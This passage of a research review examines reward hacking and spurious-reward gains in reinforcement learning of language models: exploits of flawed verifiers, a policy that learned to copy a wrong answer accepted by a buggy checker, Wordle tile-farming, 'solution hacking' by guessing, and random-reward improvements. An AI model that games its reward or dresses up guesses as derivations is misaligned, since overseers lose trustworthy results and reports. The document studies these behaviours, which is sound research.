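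A training experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that had not been through RLVR on the train tasks for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier as the reward and the other with the renamed check. With the original verifier as the reward, the scores from both checks rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the renamed check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

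The comparison has only one run per verifier, but the gap is large and the runs differed only in the reward. Listing would have earned full reward from the first step, so the 250-step delay probably reflects how rarely the model listed at first. The timing resembles Prime Intellect's result with the hidden word "silver", which spread sooner when the visible score could not improve. Here, though, we can't tell whether the model turned to listing because its real rules had stopped improving, or whether the rules stopped improving because it had turned to listing.

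### Exploits that did not take hold

A fair test of baselines also needs cases in which no exploit emerged. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* reports seven consecutive cases of this kind. In Wordle, the player tries to find a secret word. After each guess, a green tile marks a correct letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a correct letter in the wrong place. The author started with a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct that had already learned the game from a scripted player, then trained it on a version with 156 possible words.

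The reward counted coloured tiles, so a policy could try to collect tiles for as long as possible instead of finding the word. A run counted as successful exploitation if the average tile score rose while a truer score, which favours quick solutions, fell.

In the first four runs, the reward was the average tile score per turn. The model often just became better at Wordle, and in two runs it solved 66.5% and 68% of games, up from 57.5%. To find out why, the author wrote a greedy program that knew the secret word and always chose the guess with the highest tile score. Collecting tiles this way earned only about 0.03 or 0.04 more per turn than playing normally, when the model's average was around 0.4.

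A later version of the reward counted total points, which favours long games, and a further change made yellow tiles worth more than green ones. With both changes, a player who collected tiles could score 3.2 to 3.4 points per game, compared with about 2.0 to 2.1 for a fast solver. The untrained policy already scored higher in its longer games, so GRPO could have reinforced longer play. Midway through training, games grew to an average of six turns and the reward rose, but by the end games were short again. The final policy solved 58% of games, its average tile score had hardly changed, and the truer score had fallen only slightly. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not help either.

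Before each of the last four runs, the author predicted in writing that exploitation would emerge, and each prediction was wrong. The run with both changes was a fair test of a greedy baseline, which had found a large advantage that the policy did not learn to use. The model was capable of the strategy, because after supervised training on 16,000 examples from a scripted tile collector, its average tile score rose to 0.52 and it solved only 12.5% of games.

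The experiment used one tiny model and one seed per run. If the run with both changes used groups of eight games, as the author's standard run did, it lasted only about 800 games. All the games in a group share a secret word, so a few hard words might explain the temporary rise in length. Such results can also be noisy. One policy trained by imitation seemed to lower the truer score by 0.051, but when the author repeated the recipe twice, the changes were −0.002 and +0.002. Seven failures in such short runs are not good evidence that the exploit would never appear.

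Another experiment with the same Qwen model shows more clearly what a baseline misses. The task was to evaluate sums such as 25 − 12 − 18, and a bug planted in the checker made it also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. A program that follows this rule passes every time, but the policy never produced an answer this way.

The experimenter then kept the bug but changed the task. The prompt now gave the wrong but accepted number as the answer from "a previous attempt" and included an example of copying it. The sums were also longer, so honest attempts failed more often. Within about five training steps, the policy was copying the number every time, and its true accuracy had fallen from 64% to zero. The checker accepted the same wrong number in both versions, so a baseline using either rule would have scored 100% on both. The versions differed only in how likely the policy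 was to produce that number and how hard the sums were to solve honestly.

In a third version, an answer also had to include at least four lines of working. The checker did not verify these lines, so the policy could have written meaningless steps and then copied the number. It hardly ever did, and its true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. Only the obvious exploit emerged in these runs, but they all used the same small model, with one seed per run. A larger model might write fake working often enough for training to reinforce it.

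### Right answers by improper methods

Large models sometimes reach right answers by guessing and then write plausible working around them. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry questions. It defines solution hacking as reaching the right answer but replacing an essential step with a search, a guess or an unsupported claim. For example, one model had to identify a thallium salt from the fact that it is 81% metal. The model recalled thallium sulphate and confirmed that the percentage matched, but never checked the alternatives.

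Three language models voted on whether each solution used such a method, without seeing the correct answer. They flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts. These figures include wrong answers. Among correct answers to the competition and expert questions, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

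Specialists with doctorates also labelled 300 of the solutions. Measured against their labels, the panel missed 39% of the improper solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound ones. With those error rates, the panel would overstate any true share of improper solutions below about 30%, so its figures are lower bounds, as Ren and colleagues describe them, only where improper methods are more common than that. The panel flagged very few solutions to textbook problems, so its false-alarm rate must be much lower there. The increase with difficulty is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

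Some of the verdicts are also debatable. In one question, the model had to find six consecutive primes from their 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem called for a derivation from number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the search established the answer.

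About a quarter of the flagged solutions in mathematics relied on methods that a simple program could use, such as searching for numbers, enumerating candidates or extending a pattern. In physics and chemistry, the share was less than 7%. Most of the other flagged solutions depended on a formula or an answer that the model recalled or treated as plausible. A simple rule can't supply these, so the only realistic baseline for those solutions would be another language model, or the same model answering without a derivation.

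The format of the answer was somewhat informative about whether the panel would flag a solution. The panel flagged 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam but only 16% for PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas, though they do not claim to have shown that this caused the difference. If they are right, it makes sense for the Beam filter to take the answer's format into account.

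The researchers also told three models not to use such methods and allowed them to decline to answer. With the strictest instructions, accuracy on hard questions fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost accuracy therefore came from flagged solutions.

Ren and colleagues conjecture that RLVR encourages this behaviour, because a reward for the final answer makes guessing and checking better than giving up. They did not test this by training a model, and their results do not clearly support it. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI did not release as a reasoning model, had the highest rate. Newer versions of GPT and Gemini had lower rates than older ones, and so did Claude Opus until version 4.8, when the rate rose again. Models can already guess answers without RLVR, but none of the models presumed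 to lack RLVR listed the trains. Testing whether RLVR makes guessing more common would require running the same audit on one model before and after RLVR training.

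## Gains from random or incorrect rewards

A language model can get better at mathematics even when a coin toss decides which of its answers earn a reward. Neither a heuristic baseline nor an audit of the verifier can predict such a gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) proves that if every reward is an independent coin toss, replacing the verifier with another does not change the probability of any training run. The same reasoning applies to task shortcuts, since a response that follows one is no more likely to earn a reward than any other. The improvement has to come from the model, the prompts and the training algorithm.

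Scores can rise even when rewards are random or incorrect, so a designer who sees them rise during ordinary training may credit the reward, or a shortcut it reinforces, with a change that would have happened anyway.

### Five rewards for one model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five different rewards. They tested the model on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, where it scored 49.4% before training.

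| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A specific wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Training for the third row used only the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. Many of these answers were close to the right ones, so the reward may have reinforced reasoning that was mostly sound. The gains from the coin toss are harder to explain. They came more slowly than the gains from the other rewards, but they also appeared when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%.

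Even if most of the randomly rewarded answers were correct, that would not explain the gains. GRPO penalises answers whose reward is below the group's average, and most of those would be correct too.

The gains depended heavily on the model and the test. With spurious rewards, the scores of Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or fell. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from true ones. On AIME 2025, which was newer than any of the models' training data, true rewards were clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

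### A switch to writing code

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the model writing Python code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%.

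In one random-reward run, the model solved 78 more problems after 150 steps than before training. Most of this gain came from switching from words to code. The model made that switch on 142 problems, and its accuracy on them rose from 23.9% to 69.0%, a gain of 64 problems. On the 268 problems that it attempted in code both before and after training, accuracy fell slightly.

Python use doesn't account for all of the gains. When the researchers withheld the reward from any response containing Python, rewarding boxed answers no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500. They suggest that training also strengthened other useful behaviors, such as avoiding repetition.

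With true rewards, the share of code rose quickly and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words. Nguyen and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math ended up reasoning in words after training with true rewards. Random rewards can strengthen a habit, but they don't show the model when another method has become better.

### Does clipping favour habits?

A coin toss has no preference for code, so something else must push the model towards it. Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, a standard part of GRPO that limits how far the policy can move from the version that produced the rollouts. The algorithm divides each token's current probability by its probability at the time of sampling, and typically starts clipping when this ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. With random rewards, the effect depends on the ratio:

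- Between 0.8 and 1.2, rewards and penalties cancel on average.
- Above 1.2, only penalties still count, so the token's probability tends to fall.
- Below 0.8, only rewards still count, so the probability tends to rise.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper clipping limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit takes effect and the average push is upwards. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel. Clipping should therefore raise the probability of tokens the model is already nearly certain to write.

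To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. Training produced no reliable improvement within 650 steps with any of them, although individual runs got better or worse by chance. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism open, but the abstract of the 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with similar settings and got the opposite result. Runs without clipping often improved, while some runs with clipping got worse. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

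That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. With random rewards, the ordinary part of the update averages to zero, so its total grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total from a consistent bias grows in proportion to the number of updates. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise would equal it in total after about 290 updates. A bigger problem for the clipping explanation is that two teams trained the same model without clipping and reached opposite conclusions, which suggests that chance differences between runs are large compared with any effect of clipping.

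Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help models that are already strong. If *n* of the *G* responses in a group are correct, they calculate how much advantage the correct responses lose, on average, because the rewards are random:

expected loss = *n*(*G* − *n*) / *G*

With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. But this loss equals the total advantage that true rewards would have given the correct responses, so under random rewards their advantage averages zero. The loss is also the same for 2 correct responses as for 14. The formula may help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

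Chen and colleagues' experiments do show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen2.5-Math. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before training became unstable and its score dropped sharply. It also improved with clipping. They conclude that memorized test problems cannot explain the gains. However, they say that both the original Llama model and the stronger model show signs of having seen MATH-500, so the Llama result is a poor test of memorization.

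### Memorized test problems

Wu and colleagues tested for memorization by showing models the first 60% of each problem and counting how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

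In one example, given only "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the question, which was about 2²⁴ being a perfect *n*th power, and gave the right answer, 7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench, whose problems are newer than the model.

This is very strong evidence that the model had seen MATH-500. It's weaker evidence that memory caused the gains from random rewards, since a model can know a test set and also have useful habits. Wu and colleagues therefore built a clean benchmark, RandomCalculation, whose generator combines whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes into arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of a given length and tested it on 300 others. The answers were often long decimals, so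 the true reward gave partial credit for coming close:

reward = 1 − ½ min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − ½ min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

Here *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the correct one (the full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). With true rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains on five-step expressions, which faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding the opposite of the true score quickly ruined performance.

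Wu and colleagues conclude that memorization, rather than mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. Memorization is a plausible explanation, but their benchmark of long arithmetic expressions removes much of the choice of method as well as the memorized answers. On MATH-500, the model could choose how to solve a problem, and it was about twice as accurate when it chose code. With a long arithmetic expression, it has to do the same calculations whether it writes them in Python or in words. The lack of a gain on arithmetic could therefore mean that the model had no answers to remember, or that it had no better method to switch to.

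### A memory circuit

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, examined the internals of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with spurious rewards to explain why the model had gotten half of the problems wrong if it had already memorized so many answers. On MATH-500, training raised the probability the model assigned to the correct answers but lowered the probability it assigned to the text as a whole. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. Yan and colleagues interpret the change in Qwen as a shift from reasoning to retrieval.

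They then copied activations from the trained model into the untrained one to find the layers responsible, and settled on layers 18 to 20. To check this, they restored the original weights in part of those layers and retested problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Accuracy on these problems fell from 98% to 86% for MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% for Minerva.

However, the untrained model scored 78% in this test on the same MATH-500 problems, which the researchers had selected because it got them wrong. It probably solved many of them on some attempts but not others. Selecting such problems exaggerates the effect of training, because the model would have gotten some of them right on a second attempt without any training.

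A more targeted test halves the activity of 50 neurons only when a small classifier that reads layer 19 predicts that the model is about to retrieve an answer from memory. The classifier triggered this intervention on 79 of 128 MATH-500 problems that had changed from wrong to right, and 19 of the 128 became wrong again. It never triggered the intervention on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. Memory therefore seems to explain some of the new successes. The intervention reversed only 15% of them, but it may have suppressed retrieval only partly, so the share due to memory could be much higher.

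Yan and colleagues treat Minerva as contaminated because spurious rewards produced an especially large gain on it. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of Minerva's 272 problems in the truncation test. Either the model memorized Minerva in a form the test cannot detect, or something other than memorization caused most of the gain.

### Random rewards on fresh problems

Mao and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can improve without having memorized the answers. They took checkpoints from different points in OLMo 2's training and gave each one 500 steps of reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

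Early in pretraining, neither true nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 2.5%, but true rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. The next stage, mid-training, used more curated and task-focused data. After five billion tokens of it, the model scored 13.5%, and random rewards raised this by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%.

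Random rewards do not reliably produce gains. Across twelve checkpoints from mid-training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded +10 points at only three.

Another experiment is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' explanation. Mao and colleagues recorded responses from the mid-training checkpoint, then used them to train that checkpoint and the one from the end of pretraining, with the same random rewards. The pretraining checkpoint gained an average of 2.9 points and the mid-training checkpoint gained 13.7. Both learned from the same right and wrong answers, so the difference must come from what they had already learned.

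The researchers also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run scored above 23%. The best of 32 runs overstates the typical result, but the difference between the two conditions is large. Because the training prompts contained no problems, a heuristic baseline would have had no patterns in the problems to exploit.

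### Cheap tests before training

Since these gains come from the starting model, a designer can look for them there, most simply by changing the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template made the untrained model much less accurate, and that random rewards mostly restored the accuracy it had without the template. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of Shao and colleagues' paper, mentions criticism that the untrained model's score should have been about 64.3% rather than 49.4%. Measured from the higher score, random rewards added only 6.5 points and true rewards 14.2. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the untrained model when that model is given a few worked examples in its prompt.

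Shao and colleagues report that prompting the model with placeholder text can greatly improve its score, and *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* gives a gain of 19.4 points from one irrelevant prompt. They also tried forcing the model to begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Change to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None, default prompt | 49.4% |
| Forced Python opening | 64.4% |
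| Irrelevant prompt | 68.8% |
| Training with random rewards | 70.8% |
| Training with true rewards | 78.5% |

Forcing the Python opening takes no training and recovers 15.0 of the 21.4 points. It also gives a correct warning about Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose accuracy fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. But a designer who tested only this opening would have been misled about the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 19.4 points with it and still improved when trained on wrong answers. That model already wrote code in 92.2% of its responses and was more accurate when it reasoned in words, so most of its improvement came from giving up code.

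Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, developed a way to search for a good opening without knowing the correct answers:

1. Find the 20 two-token openings that the model is most likely to write, averaged over 30 problems.
2. Sample 16 responses to each problem with each opening.
3. Discard openings that often lead to no answer, and choose the one whose responses agree with each other most.

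The search takes 9,600 responses, far fewer than a typical training run. For Olmo-3-7B, it chose an opening made up of a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". Forcing the model to start with this opening raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, while a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about as high as reinforcement learning did.

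Reinforcement learning had made these openings more likely, raising the probability of Olmo's from 0.14 to 0.65 and of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. After the first two tokens, the trained and untrained models made similar predictions when given the same preceding text. Longer responses don't explain the improvement, because some openings produced responses twice as long but scored worse than no forced opening.

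Propensity matters here too. "Okay" without the full stop and blank line worked almost as well, at 74.9%, but on average 541 other tokens were more likely to come first, so training would have had little chance to reinforce it.

Wang and colleagues also showed where such a habit can come from. In Olmo's mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples began with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and trained the model again. When forced to open with "Chicken", this model scored 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited version. No rule applied to the test problems could have predicted this effect of the training data.

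These runs used true rewards, so they show how much of an ordinary gain may come from a change in how the model usually responds, but they don't show what random rewards would have done. The method also depends on the model. The researchers found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Freshly generated tasks

A newly generated puzzle has no stored answer to retrieve, which removes one source of these gains but also makes the truncation test of little use. A model that fails to complete a truncated puzzle could still improve by changing its format or method, as OLMo 2 did on new arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and Yan and colleagues found that it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suspect the model had only learned to lay out its solutions better.

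Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains an open question, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. A designer can account for these gains without knowing their cause. The designer can compare the trained policy with the untrained model under its best prompt and opening instead of the default ones, or train a second copy of the model on the same task with random rewards. If both copies improve equally, the designer has no reason to think the first one learned a shortcut from its rewards.

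One random-reward run would not be enough to show whether random rewards can improve a model. At the OLMo 2 checkpoint with the largest average gain, only half of the runs improved sharply, so a single run would have missed the effect half the time. Four runs would all have missed it about 6% of the time.

The second copy, trained with random rewards, would also help test whether a policy follows a baseline's rule. Suppose a policy trained on the number puzzle often gives the length of the longest unbroken stretch. If the second copy does so just as often, the policy probably had that habit already or picked it up without help from the reward. None of these experiments measured whether random rewards make a task shortcut more common, but if random rewards strengthen existing habits, they could strengthen a shortcut the model already uses.
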